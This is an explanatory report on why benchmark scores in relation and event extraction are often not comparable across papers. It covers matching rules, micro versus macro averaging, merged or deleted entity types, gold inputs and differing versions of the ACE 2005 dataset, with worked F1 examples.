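# Comparing Benchmark Scores Across Papers: Evaluation Protocols, Entity Schemas and Pipeline Simplifications

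## What a published score depends on

A benchmark is a shared test for comparing computer systems that do the same job. In machine learning it usually consists of a dataset, which pairs each input with a correct answer, and a metric, which summarizes a system's performance on that dataset as a single number. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a community of researchers has to adopt the combination as its common framework for comparing methods. The system with the best score counts as the "state of the art", so a paper that proposes a new method tends to support it with a table comparing its score with those of existing methods, called baselines.

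Comparing benchmark scores goes back to the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored work on speech recognition and machine translation under what researchers call the Common Task Framework. It combined public training data, a set of enrolled competitors, and a referee who scored every submission. Without such an arrangement, researchers had trouble telling whether their field was improving. Raji and colleagues recount that before the mid-1990s, researchers reported results on a common set of images for few face recognition algorithms, and nobody could make informed comparisons among them. Much of the literature now lacks a referee. Researchers often download the test data, score their system with their own code, and print the result next to numbers that others produced with theirs.

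### One sentence, several tasks

Information extraction, the branch of language processing that turns text into database entries, shows how much room this leaves. Take a sentence slightly shortened from an airline story that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use to introduce the field:

> American Airlines, a unit of AMR, matched the move, spokesman Tim Wagner said.

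An extraction system first finds the entities, here American Airlines, AMR and Tim Wagner, and gives each one a type from a fixed list called the entity schema. American Airlines and AMR are organizations, and Tim Wagner is a person. Relation extraction then looks for links between pairs of entities, such as that Tim Wagner works for American Airlines and that American Airlines is a subsidiary of AMR. Event extraction looks for events and the entities that take part in them, so a system should pick out "matched" as an event and American Airlines as the company that matched a rival's fare increase. Errors in earlier steps carry over into later ones, so a system that misses Tim Wagner cannot identify his employer.

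Scoring requires people to first mark the right answers by hand. These marks are called gold annotations, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists "reference" and "ground truth" as other names for them.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the gold annotations for the sentence are the three entities above, and a system predicts four: American Airlines as an organization, Tim Wagner as a person, AMR as a location, and "spokesman" as a person. Two predictions agree with a gold annotation in both position and type. These are the true positives, or TP. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of gold annotations that the system found, 2/3 ≈ 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that leans towards the lower value:

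F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (predictions + gold annotations)

The second form follows on substituting TP/predictions for precision and TP/gold annotations for recall. For the example it gives 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

If a match requires only the correct position, regardless of entity type, AMR becomes a correct prediction, TP rises to three, and F1 rises to 6/7 ≈ 0.86, even though the system's output is unchanged.

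Researchers do not simply report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, because a program can score high on it while finding nothing. The same textbook's chapter on *Logistic Regression* gives the example of a million tweets, of which 100 are about a certain pie company. A program that answers "not about pie" every time is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100. Entities and relations are similarly rare, since most stretches of text are neither.

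### Micro and macro averages

Most schemas have several types, and there are two common ways to combine them. Micro-F1 pools the predictions and gold annotations of all types and computes one F1. Macro-F1 computes an F1 for each type and averages the results, so that a rare type weighs as much as a frequent one. Imagine a test set with 90 organizations and 10 persons, and two systems that each predict exactly 90 organizations and 10 persons, some of them wrongly:

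| | Organizations (90) | Persons (10) | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 81 correct, F1 0.90 | 3 correct, F1 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| System B | 72 correct, F1 0.80 | 8 correct, F1 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

System A has the higher micro-F1 and System B has the higher macro-F1. This is called a rank reversal, and both averages are correct. A is the better choice for someone who wants as many correct entries as possible, and B is better for someone who cares about persons.

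Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro-F1". One averages the F1 scores of the types, as above. The other averages precision over the types, averages recall over the types, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. The formulas give the same score when precision equals recall within every type, as it does in the table, but otherwise their scores can differ by as much as 0.5.

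An example from their paper comes close to that limit. A two-class classifier assigns 10,100 items to the first class, of which 100 belong there, and 100 items to the second, all correctly. Precision is about 0.01 and recall is 1 in the first class, and these values are swapped in the second. Each class has an F1 of about 0.02, so the first formula gives 0.02. Average precision and average recall are both about 0.505, so the second formula gives 0.505. The choice of formula can also reverse rankings. In another of their examples, tilting a classifier towards one class raised the second formula's result from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the first's from 0.49 to 0.48. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula, which averages the F1 scores, and ask authors at least to state which one they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites papers that used the second formula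 as late as 2022.

### What has to match

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that two scores reported under the same benchmark name are comparable only if six components also match. Their paper is about language models that use tools over several steps, but this point applies to any benchmark.

- *Task definition.* Both systems must have the same job. Bassignana and Plank (2022), in *What Do You Mean by Relation Extraction?*, went through five years of papers with "relation extraction" in the title from the main conferences on language processing. Most of the papers took the entities as given and a minority had the system find them. Often the authors could not tell whether a system also had to recognize pairs with no relation, such as, perhaps, AMR and Tim Wagner in the airline sentence.

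- *Data version and split.* Both scores must come from the same test items with the same gold annotations. Researchers normally divide a dataset into a training set, from which the system learns, a development set, on which they tune its settings, and a test set, which they hold back for the final score. The name of a dataset does not settle its contents. For ACE05, a standard collection of news and conversation, Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2020), in *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, counted 14,521 sentences where two earlier papers had reported 10,573. Annotators can also disagree about the same text. Bassignana and Plank found 307 research abstracts that appear in two datasets, with 1,087 relations in one and 2,476 in the other. Only 394 pairs of entities carry a relation in both, and 67 of those have conflicting labels.

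- *Inputs supplied.* Neither system may receive a part of the answer that the other has to work out. The organizers of a 2018 competition on scientific abstracts kept this straight by setting up two separate sub-tasks for classifying relations, one on entities that people had marked and one on entities that software had marked. Scoring a later stage on correct answers from the earlier ones is gold-input evaluation.

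- *Matching rule.* The same prediction must count as correct in both papers. Under what Jurafsky and Martin call labeled scoring, a system must name the right relation between Tim Wagner and American Airlines; under unlabeled scoring it need only detect that the two are related. Another choice concerns the entities at either end of the relation, whose types must be right under Strict evaluation but not under Boundaries evaluation.

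- *Averaging.* Both papers must combine types in the same way. On CoNLL04, a small set of news sentences, Taillé and colleagues found one group of papers that reported micro-F1 and another that reported macro-F1.

- *Training resources.* A gap between two scores is evidence for a new method only if the systems had similar data, pretraining and tuning behind them. Taillé and colleagues trained one model on the ACE05 training set alone and again on the training and development sets together. Its F1 for relations rose from 59.6 to 61.2, on a scale of 0 to 100. That is not much more than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.3 points. But two of the published scores that they list for the same task, 59.6 from 2018 and 60.2 from 2019, are closer together still.

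All of these except training resources belong to the evaluation protocol, the full set of choices that turns a system's outputs into a score.

### Reproducible, comparable, useful

People arguing about benchmarks often confuse three separate questions. One is whether a score is reproducible, meaning that someone else who ran the same system under the same protocol would get the same number. Reproducibility can fail before any system runs, because a benchmark's paper and its code may specify different protocols. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models, therefore records the procedure in the documentation and the one in the released code separately, and notes how the auditors resolved each gap or contradiction.

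Two scores can each be reproducible without being comparable. If System A has a micro-F1 of 0.84 and System B has a macro-F1 of 0.80, anyone with the data could reproduce both figures, but they would not show which system is better. Software can detect some mismatches. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, includes a check that flags a model whenever its scores on one benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, either between setups or between the organizations that report them. The check is coarse, since on a scale of 0 to 100 it ignores differences of up to five points, and many papers claim progress on less than that.

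Raji and colleagues also question whether benchmarks measure anything useful. They discuss this as construct validity, which is how well a dataset and metric represent the ability that researchers draw conclusions about. They argue that no finite dataset can measure general vision or general language understanding, as researchers have taken ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests, to do. They also cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. Those comparisons could all have been fair, since matching the six components does not make a benchmark valid. Nor does using a valid benchmark make scores comparable when a table mixes protocols.

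### Copied and rerun scores

Authors can copy a baseline's score from another publication, usually the one that introduced the baseline, or rerun the baseline under their own protocol. Copying takes little work, and sometimes it is the only option because the earlier system is not available. It does no harm if all the components match, but the reader has to trust that they do. Rerunning lets authors evaluate both systems with the same test data, matching rule and averaging. It does not guarantee equal effort, since authors who retrain a baseline may tune it less carefully than their own system.

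Even well-funded developers commonly copy comparison scores from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports that accompanied the release of language models. In 22 of them, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports, and in 8 the developers had rerun the competing models under one setup. Two language models read and coded the reports, and a program checked that each passage they quoted was in the report. No person has yet checked the coding, but the two models agreed well on these items, so the rough proportions are probably sound.

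In the relation extraction papers they studied, Taillé and colleagues found that researchers compared their results with reported scores and rarely tried to reimplement another group's system. They thought this was understandable, because such systems are complicated and often come without documented code. But they pointed out that running one baseline, the most similar earlier system, would be enough to expose a difference in metrics or data.

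## Relation extraction: ignoring, merging or dropping entity types

Taillé and colleagues compared end-to-end relation extraction systems, which carry out every step from raw text to relations. A predicted relation can go wrong at any step, and researchers disagree about which mistakes should count against it. Some ignore entity types when scoring. Others merge several types into one before training, or remove a type altogether. These operations affect F1 differently, but papers report the result as F1 in every case.

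### Three rules for a correct relation

Everyone requires the relation type to be right. The rules differ in what they ask of the two entities that the relation connects, which are called its arguments. Taillé and colleagues use three names that Bekoulis and colleagues gave them in 2018:

- *Strict*: both arguments must have the right position in the text and the right entity type.
- *Boundaries*: both arguments must have the right position. Their types do not matter.
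- *Relaxed*: the system gives a type to each word, and an argument of several words is correct if at least one of its words has the right type.

In the airline sentence, the gold annotation links Tim Wagner, a person, to American Airlines, an organization. A system that finds the link but labels American Airlines a location is right under Boundaries and wrong under Strict and Relaxed. A system that finds only the word "Airlines" and labels it an organization is right under Relaxed and wrong under the other two. Every Strict match is also a Boundaries match, but Boundaries and Relaxed each accept some matches that the other rejects.

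Taillé and colleagues reject the Relaxed rule for end-to-end systems because it removes the need to find where an entity begins and ends, which is part of their task.

### Published comparisons that mixed the rules

The most common mistake they found was comparing a new system's Boundaries score with older Strict scores. Zheng and colleagues did this in 2017 on the ACE datasets, as did Luan and colleagues and Wadden and colleagues in 2019. Li and Ji had reported both scores for their 2014 system on ACE05, 49.5 Strict and 52.1 Boundaries. The 2017 system of Zheng and colleagues also has a Boundaries score of 52.1, so its apparent gain of 2.6 points over Li and Ji's Strict score comes entirely from the difference in metrics.

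On CoNLL04 the protocols differ in more than the matching rule. In 2014 Miwa and Sasaki used Strict evaluation with micro-F1. In 2016 Gupta and colleagues built on the same method but adopted the Relaxed rule, discarded the entity type "Other", released a new train/test split and averaged with macro-F1. Bekoulis and colleagues reported results for their 2018 method under both protocols. Its relation score was 62.0 under the older protocol and 68.0 under the newer one, and its entity scores were 83.6 and 93.0. Later papers mixed the two protocols. Nguyen and Verspoor described their evaluation as Strict but left out "Other" and used macro-F1. Giorgi and colleagues said they used Miwa and Sasaki's split but linked to the one by Gupta and colleagues.

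A 2019 paper by Sanh and colleagues describes Strict evaluation, but its code ignores the argument types and checks only the last word of each argument, which is even looser than Boundaries. The code also removes every ACE05 sentence without a relation from both the training and test sets. Neither change is easy to see in the paper, and Taillé and colleagues found them by reading the code.

Removing such sentences raises a system's F1 because the only mistake it can make in them is to predict a relation that isn't there. Suppose a test set has 100 gold relations and a system predicts 120, of which 60 are right and 20 are in sentences without any relation. Its F1 is 2 × 60 / (120 + 100) ≈ 0.55. Without those sentences it has 100 predictions, and F1 becomes 120 / 200 = 0.60. This may have happened with ChemProt, a collection of research abstracts in which experts marked interactions between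 chemicals and proteins. According to Ai and Kavuluru (2023), in *End-to-End Models for Chemical–Protein Interaction Extraction*, one recent paper appears to have inadvertently tested its system only on sentences that contain a relation. In ChemProt, 83% of the test sentences contain none.

The last mistake concerns the development set. Researchers who work on CoNLL04 usually add it to the training data, because they have never agreed on what it should contain. On ACE05 some add it and some do not. The extra data raised the score of the model based on BERT, a pretrained language model, by 1.6 points, as reported in the previous section. It made almost no difference to an older kind of network that Taillé and colleagues also trained, which scored 49.4 without it and 49.3 with it. So readers cannot correct a published score for the extra data by subtracting a fixed amount.

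### How much the rule is worth

Taillé and colleagues varied two parts of one recent design, by Eberts and Ulges, rather than rebuilding every published system. The first part was the encoder, which turns words into numbers. It was either BERT or a BiLSTM, a smaller network without BERT's pretraining that starts from fixed word vectors. The second was the method for finding entities. Sequence tagging labels each word as the beginning, inside or end of an entity, while span classification classifies every stretch of up to ten words as an entity or not. They trained each of the four combinations five times on each dataset and scored every run under both rules. The relation scores below are test-set averages for models trained without the development data. Standard deviations on ACE05 ranged from 1.0 to 1.4 points.

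| Encoder and entity finder | ACE05 Strict | ACE05 Boundaries | CoNLL04 Strict | CoNLL04 Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, spans | 59.6 | 62.9 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| BERT, tagging | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| BiLSTM, spans | 49.4 | 51.9 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| BiLSTM, tagging | 50.3 | 52.8 | 60.6 | 60.7 |

On ACE05 the looser rule adds 2.5 to 3.3 points, or about 5% of the score. Both columns come from the same runs, so random variation between training runs explains little of the difference. The gain is large for this literature. The best Strict scores for ACE05 in three papers from 2018 and 2019 were 59.6, 60.2 and 62.8. Wadden and colleagues' Boundaries score of 63.4 is higher than all three, but if their system also gained about three points from the looser rule, its Strict score would be near 60, below the highest of the three.

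On CoNLL04 the rule changes scores by at most 0.3 points. One reason is that CoNLL04 has only four entity types, compared with seven in ACE05, so a system has fewer ways to pick the wrong one. Another is that each relation type in CoNLL04 goes with exactly one ordered pair of entity types. "Live In", for instance, always connects a person to a location. A system that has learned this will hardly ever predict "Live In" between two entities without also labelling them person and location, so a relation that is correct under Boundaries is nearly always correct under Strict. In ACE05 the relation "part–whole" alone occurs with nine different pairs of types, so the relation type narrows down the entity types much less. Better entity recognition on CoNLL04 does not explain the result, because the BERT models' entity scores on the two datasets are close (86.5 and 86.2 with spans).

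The same table shows that recent progress came from pretraining. Replacing the BiLSTM with BERT adds about ten points on ACE05 and eight to twelve on CoNLL04. Span classification adds nothing, and with the BiLSTM on CoNLL04 it is 4.5 points worse than tagging. It can find overlapping entities, but these two datasets have none, and Taillé and colleagues limited their conclusion to such data. Earlier papers had introduced pretraining together with a new architecture, so nobody could tell which had raised the score. The experiment also suggests how hard it is to reproduce published scores. Eberts and Ulges had reported 71.5 on CoNLL04, while the closely related version here reached 70.1 with the development data included. Taillé and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to training procedure and settings.

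### Ignoring, merging and deleting types

Boundaries evaluation leaves entity types out of the scoring. Authors can also merge two or more types under one label, or delete a type from the data. The arithmetic from the previous section shows how each operation affects a score, at least when the system's predictions stay fixed.

Let P be the number of predictions, G the number of gold annotations and TP the number of matches, so that micro-F1 is 2TP / (P + G). Merging entity types replaces labels in both the predictions and the gold annotations, so "city" and "country" might both become "location". Existing matches remain, and some predictions that differed from a gold annotation only in type now match. TP can rise but cannot fall, and P and G do not change, so **merging cannot lower micro-F1**. Ignoring entity types is the extreme case, in which all of them become one label.

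Suppose that a paper introduces System A, and that the test set has 100 gold relations. Systems A and B each predict 100.

| | Right, with both argument types | Right except for an argument type | Strict F1 | Boundaries F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| System B | 70 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

System B is better under either rule. But if the paper reports A's Boundaries score and copies B's Strict score from an earlier publication, its table shows 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B, and A appears to be better. We also can't tell from the copied score which system is ahead under Boundaries. If B had only 5 relations in the second column, its Boundaries score would be 0.75. A would then lead under Boundaries and B under Strict, and the choice between them would depend on whether the user needs the types.

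A comparison that mixes the rules in the opposite direction is safe. If a system's Strict score is higher than another system's Boundaries score on the same test data, the first system is ahead under both rules, because a Boundaries score is never lower than the Strict score for the same predictions.

The guarantee about merging has three exceptions. The first is macro-F1, which can fall even when the system's output stays the same. Suppose a system finds all 10 mentions of a rare type with no false alarms (F1 1.00). For a frequent type with 90 gold mentions, it makes 90 predictions, 45 of them correct (F1 0.50). Its macro-F1 is 0.75. If the two types are merged and the system never confused them, macro-F1 falls to 55/100 = 0.55, while micro-F1 is 0.55 both before and after merging.

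The second exception arises when merging creates duplicates, because many scoring programs count identical entries once. Suppose the gold annotations list two different relations between the same state and city, and the system finds both. It also makes one wrong prediction elsewhere and misses one gold relation. With P = 3, G = 3 and TP = 2, F1 is 0.67. If the two relations merge into one label and the program removes the duplicates, P and G fall to 2, TP falls to 1, and F1 drops to 0.50. Removing duplicates can also raise a score. A system that predicts one entity under two types normally gets a false positive for the wrong type, but if those types are merged, the two predictions count as one correct prediction.

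The third exception is retraining. A system trained on merged types makes different predictions, so the argument does not apply to its score.

Deleting an entity type can raise or lower micro-F1, which is an average of the per-type F1 scores weighted by each type's P + G. Removing a type from both the predictions and the gold annotations raises the overall score if the system scored below it on that type, and lowers it if the system scored above it. System A in the previous section, with 0.90 on organizations and 0.30 on persons, would go from 0.84 to 0.90 if the test dropped persons. If authors delete a type's gold annotations but keep the system's predictions of it, each of those predictions counts as an error.

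### Merged types in ChemProt and NYT10

The merging of entity types in ChemProt is easy to overlook. *Chemical–protein interaction extraction via contextualized word representations and multihead attention* describes three types in the original annotation: CHEMICAL for chemicals, GENE-Y for genes and proteins that correspond to an identifier in a biological database, and GENE-N for those that do not. Ai and Kavuluru list only CHEMICAL and GENE. Merging the gene types makes sense for their task, which is to say how a chemical acts on a gene or protein, whether or not a database has an entry for it. But a system that labels a GENE-Y entity as GENE-N makes an error only under the original types. Two papers could therefore both correctly report a Strict F1 on ChemProt while scoring different sets of entity types.

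The type list is only one reason ChemProt scores differ. Most papers and benchmarks supply the entities and ask only for the relation, while Ai and Kavuluru have the system find them. Papers also split the text into units differently. ChemProt contains the protein name "Na+-K+-2Cl- cotransporter", and annotators also marked the chemicals "Na+" and "K+" inside it. A standard tool for biomedical text treats "Na+-K+-2Cl-" as one unit, so a system that works on those units cannot mark "Na+" at all. Ai and Kavuluru report that Wadden and colleagues lost about 10% of the entities and 20% of the relations this way. Zuo and Zhang, who split the units further, lost 2% of each. Ai and Kavuluru's own finer division lost 0.4% of the entities and 1.37% of the relations in the training and development data. If the lost items are also missing from the gold annotations on which a paper computes recall, failing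 to find them does not lower the system's recall. The annotators also did not label every chemical–protein pair, so researchers fill in "no relation" for the rest. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020) notes that earlier work had done this slightly differently for the test data.

NYT10 is a large dataset labelled automatically by matching newspaper sentences with facts from the database Freebase. *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021) reduced its 53 relation labels, including "no relation", to 25 and then retrained models. It merged twelve relations for the capitals of regions in different countries into one, among them separate relations for the administrative, legislative and judicial capitals of an Indian state. It also merged three relations for the locations of companies, sports teams and broadcasters, and deleted fifteen others, most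 of which had very few sentences.

Scores went down, although fewer classes should make the task easier. One model's F1 fell from 38.6 to 35.8 and another's from 40.2 to 39.1. The researchers suspect that the old labels had offered a shortcut. A model could learn that any sentence whose first entity is a US state expresses the relation "capital of a US state", and the merged label no longer allows this. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the new version also removes the old one's duplicate sentences and has fewer relations.

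Readers cannot tell from a dataset's name which labels a paper used. Arzt and Hanbury (2024), in *Beyond the Numbers*, examine an "NYT" dataset that they trace to the same 2010 source. Like the reduced NYT10, it has 24 relations and a label for no relation, but the two sets of 24 differ. Arzt and Hanbury's version includes a relation between people and their professions, which has only two examples and was deleted from the reduced NYT10. Six of the 24 relations in their version have fewer than 50 examples, while the relation for places that contain other places accounts for nearly half of all the examples that express a relation. Deleting a few of the rare relations would hardly change micro-F1 but could change macro-F1 a great deal.

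### Training without types

Some researchers drop type labels from the first step to see whether the later steps improve. *An Empirical Study on Finding Spans* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) tested this on ACE 2005 with systems that learn to extract entities, relations and events together. In one version the first step marked spans of text with their types, such as the beginning of a person's name, while in the other it marked only where each span began and continued. Each result is an average of three runs.

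The effect depended on how the system found its entities. Untyped labels raised relation F1 by 9.6 points with sequence tagging and by 1.0 with span enumeration, which considers every stretch of text up to a certain length. They lowered it by 27.3 points with boundary prediction, which first looks for likely beginnings and endings and then pairs them. Gu and colleagues think that types in the tags interfere with the other things a jointly trained system has to learn. In boundary prediction, the types may help the second step reject bad candidates from the first.

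The effects with sequence tagging and boundary prediction are much larger than the roughly three points that Taillé and colleagues measured for ignoring types at scoring time. They also go in opposite directions, which is possible because removing types from the training labels changes the system. A paper that reports results "without entity types" therefore needs to say whether the types were missing from the training labels or only from the scoring.

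### Supplying the correct types

In the reverse case, a system receives entity types that it would otherwise have to predict. In relation classification, the input marks two entities and the system names the relation between them. Many of the best systems also use the entity types that human annotators assigned. This is gold-input evaluation, and it leaves unclear how much of a score depends on the annotators' labels.

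Dai, Karimi and Wan (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Entity Type in Relation Classification*, measured the effect of entity types on six datasets of news, clinical notes and research papers. They compared several ways of giving a language model the types. The most successful was to write the types into the sentence, next to the entities and between special markers. Compared with markers that show only positions, this raised micro-F1 by 1.4 points and macro-F1 by 2.4 points on average. On test examples with entities that had not occurred in training, it raised micro-F1 by 3.4 points.

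They also trained a model that saw nothing of the sentence except the two types. On RadGraph, a set of radiology reports, it reached a micro-F1 of 74.2, where random guessing gave 22.3. On a dataset of drug interactions it reached 4.2. Dai and colleagues explain the contrast with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a relation r and a pair of entity types e occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

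PMI(r, e) = log ( #(r, e) × |D| / ( #(r) × #(e) ) )

Here # counts training examples and |D| is their total number. For example, out of 1,000 examples, 50 might carry the relation "Live In" and 100 might connect a person to a location. If relation and types were independent, about 5 examples would have both, and the PMI would be log 1 = 0. If all 50 "Live In" examples connect a person to a location, as they would in CoNLL04, the PMI is log 10. The values lie close to zero on the drug interactions and on SciERC, a set of computer science abstracts, but they spread widely on the other four datasets, so the types there are quite informative about the relation.

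On those four datasets, types are also dangerous when they are wrong. Dai and colleagues replaced a share of the correct types in the test data with the likeliest wrong type according to an entity recognizer. With 10% of the types wrong, the marker-based model lost between 6.3 and 9.1 points. Subtracting these losses from its score with correct types gives the last column:

| Dataset | Positions only | Correct types | 10% of types wrong |
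|---|---|---|---|
| I2B2-2010 (clinical notes) | 80.4 | 82.2 | 73.5 |
| Re-TACRED (news and web) | 90.5 | 90.7 | 81.6 |
| TACRED (news and web) | 70.2 | 73.9 | 67.6 |
| RadGraph (radiology) | 93.8 | 95.9 | 89.2 |

The model that reads types wins on all four datasets when the types are correct, but loses on all four when 10% of them are wrong. An error rate of 10% is realistic. The recognizers that Dai and colleagues trained chose the right type for 91% to 93% of the entities on three of the six datasets and for about 72% on the others, even though they were given the words that formed each entity. On the drug interaction data and SciERC, even 50% wrong types lowered the model's score by 1.2 points or less. A benchmark with gold inputs can therefore lead to the wrong choice of model for a working pipeline, and PMI is an easy way to see where this is likely.

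*Manual Evaluation Matters* has a related finding. On NYT10's automatic labels, RESIDE, a system that receives entity types as extra information, scored 40.5 and a simpler model scored 39.1. On hand-labelled test data, RESIDE scored 43.3 and the simpler model 56.5. The researchers suspect that RESIDE relied too much on the entity types, but they did not test this by running it without them.

### Language models against older taggers

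Type lists and position rules have become a new source of mismatch since researchers began extracting entities with large language models. Older taggers label each word of the input, so their output includes each entity's position. A language model writes its answer as text and has to get the entity schema from its instructions or training.

Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, compared nine language models with two BERT-based taggers on medical case reports with 113 entity types. The language models' instructions named 109 types, while one tagger had 112 and the other 113. Han and colleagues kept all gold annotations in the test, including any whose type was missing from a system's list. They found only one such annotation, and reporting this count lets readers see that the mismatch was harmless.

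The rule about positions mattered more. Han and colleagues did not ask the language models for positions. They converted every system's output into pairs of a label and a string and counted repeated pairs in a sentence once, which reduced 15,119 gold annotations to 12,919. The exact score required identical strings, while a looser score also accepted cases where one string contained the other. The smallest language model scored 0.833 under the looser rule, just behind the weaker tagger at 0.836, but led 0.780 to 0.764 under the exact rule. Free-text answers allow many more such rules, which a later section covers.

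Whether the eight larger language models outscored the two taggers depended on how much text they could write. Under the looser rule, the taggers scored 0.836 and 0.841. The language models scored between 0.817 and 0.830 with a limit of 900 tokens (word pieces) per answer, and the same trained models scored between 0.882 and 0.914 with limits of 2,600 or 4,096 tokens. Answers for about a fifth of the 433 test sentences had reached the lower limit, and these sentences contained about half of the gold entities. Taggers have no such limit, so the language models' lower scores at 900 tokens mostly reflect entity lists that were too long to finish.

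In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) show that language models score much lower when they have to give character positions. They trained eight models to answer in five formats. On CoNLL2003, a standard news dataset with four entity types, the models' average F1 was 93.6 when they copied the sentence and put brackets around the entities. It was 61.6 when they had to list each entity with the numbers of its first and last characters. Most of the loss reflects difficulty with counting characters more than difficulty with recognizing names.

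Smaller differences in format changed the ranking. On ACE 2005, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 88.0 when it wrote tags into the sentence, ahead of three of the four older taggers in the comparison. When it listed the entities with an index for repeated ones, it scored 84.3, behind all four. With the best format for each dataset, the language models led the older taggers by 0.2 points on CoNLL2003, based on a single run. They trailed the best tagger on the other three datasets, by as much as four points on the biomedical dataset GENIA.

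The ACE 2005 scores in this comparison also come from a different test set than the one Taillé and colleagues used, although both have seven entity types. Zhan and colleagues list ACE 2005 among the datasets with nested entities, where one entity can lie inside another, and count 1,060 test sentences. Taillé and colleagues describe ACE05 as having no overlapping entities, and their test set has 2,050 sentences. Entity scores from the two lines of work should not appear in the same column.

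### Boundaries as a second score

Boundaries evaluation is still a valid measure. Taillé and colleagues recommend that authors always report Strict scores, because these cover everything an end-to-end system has to do and most earlier papers used them. They encourage authors to add Boundaries scores, as long as they label each score and explain what the difference shows. They object to averaging the entity and relation scores, because the relation score already reflects how well the system found the entities.

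Boundaries scores are also useful when type lists differ. Researchers can compare a ChemProt system that has two entity types with one that has three by scoring both without types, which loses only information that the relation does not need. These scores are a poor fit when the output must include correct entity types, as in a database that has to distinguish companies from the people who run them.

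Comparing a system's Strict and Boundaries scores also helps to locate its errors. The span-based BERT model of Taillé and colleagues scored 59.6 Strict and 62.9 Boundaries on ACE05, so about one in twenty of the relations that passed Boundaries had a wrong argument type. Fixing all of these types would add 3.3 points to the Strict score on ACE05 and 0.2 on CoNLL04. In both datasets, nearly all of the remaining errors are missing or false relations, wrong relation types, and arguments in the wrong place, which better entity typing would not directly fix.

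## Event extraction from text: three versions of one dataset, and answers supplied in advance

An event can involve more entities than the two that a relation connects, and a system has to find the event before it can link anything to it. Researchers therefore divide event extraction into two stages. Event detection looks for the trigger, the word or phrase that most clearly signals an event, and gives it an event type. Triggers are often verbs ("attacked") or nouns ("the resignation"), but they can also be phrases such as "blew up" (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Event Extraction in Large Language Model*). Event argument extraction then finds the participants, times and places, and gives each one a role. In a sentence about Elon Musk quitting as Chief Executive of Twitter, "quitting" triggers an End-Position event, in which "Elon Musk" has the role Person and "Chief Executive" has the role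 Position.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, examined how researchers score event extraction. They collected 116 papers on the task from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2022. They also reproduced eight published models on the English part of ACE 2005, which 70% of the papers used, and averaged three training runs per model.

The models differ in the form of their output. DMCNN, DMBERT and CLEVE are classifiers that label each word or phrase in a list of candidates they are given. BiLSTM+CRF and BERT+CRF label every word of the text. EEQA and PAIE predict where each span begins and ends, and Text2Event generates its output as text. PAIE extracts only arguments, so its triggers must come from another source.

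### Three versions of ACE 2005

ACE 2005 is behind a paywall, and researchers may not pass the data on. They share preprocessing scripts instead, which are programs that turn the original files into sentences, words and labels. Peng and colleagues found three scripts in repeated use:

| | ACE-DYGIE | ACE-OneIE | ACE-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 5,055 | 5,311 | 5,349 |
| Arguments | 6,040 | 8,055 | 9,683 |
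| Argument roles | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Triggers of several words | no | yes | yes |
| Pronouns | no | yes | yes |
| Times and values | no | no | yes |
| Extent of an entity | head word | head word | full phrase |
| Share of the surveyed papers | 14% | 19% | 4% |

The smallest and largest versions differ by 6% in the number of triggers but by 60% in the number of arguments, partly because two of the scripts drop times and values, and with them 13 roles. Finally, the scripts differ in how much of a phrase a system has to find. In the airline sentence from the beginning of the report, ACE-Full keeps the whole phrase "a unit of AMR", while the other two scripts keep only its head word, "unit".

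Each script also uses a different toolkit to split the text into sentences and words. Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2023) point out in *TEXTEE* that even the same script can produce different data if researchers have different versions of its toolkit installed.

Readers usually cannot tell which version a paper used. Of the surveyed papers, 61% neither refer to a preprocessing method nor release their code, and another 2% released a script that nobody else used. Naming the script does not always help. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) says its data came from "the standard ACE pre-processing tool", but links to a script that is not among these three.

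Peng and colleagues measured the effect of the script alone by running each model on the other versions with all other settings unchanged. Trigger F1 changed by between −6.3 and +4.7 points, and argument F1 by between −15.2 and +3.4. The same change of script helps some models and hurts others, so no fixed correction would make scores from different versions comparable. For example, moving from ACE-Full to ACE-DYGIE lowered CLEVE's argument F1 by 6.2 points and raised BERT+CRF's by 2.4.

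The choice of script can also reverse a ranking. The following F1 scores for arguments all come from the same scoring rules, and PAIE uses the triggers that CLEVE predicted:

| | ACE-DYGIE | ACE-OneIE | ACE-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVE | 54.8 | 54.7 | 61.0 |
| PAIE | 56.5 | 56.7 | 52.7 |
| DMBERT | 48.1 | 47.2 | 54.8 |
| Text2Event | 50.0 | 51.6 | 50.0 |

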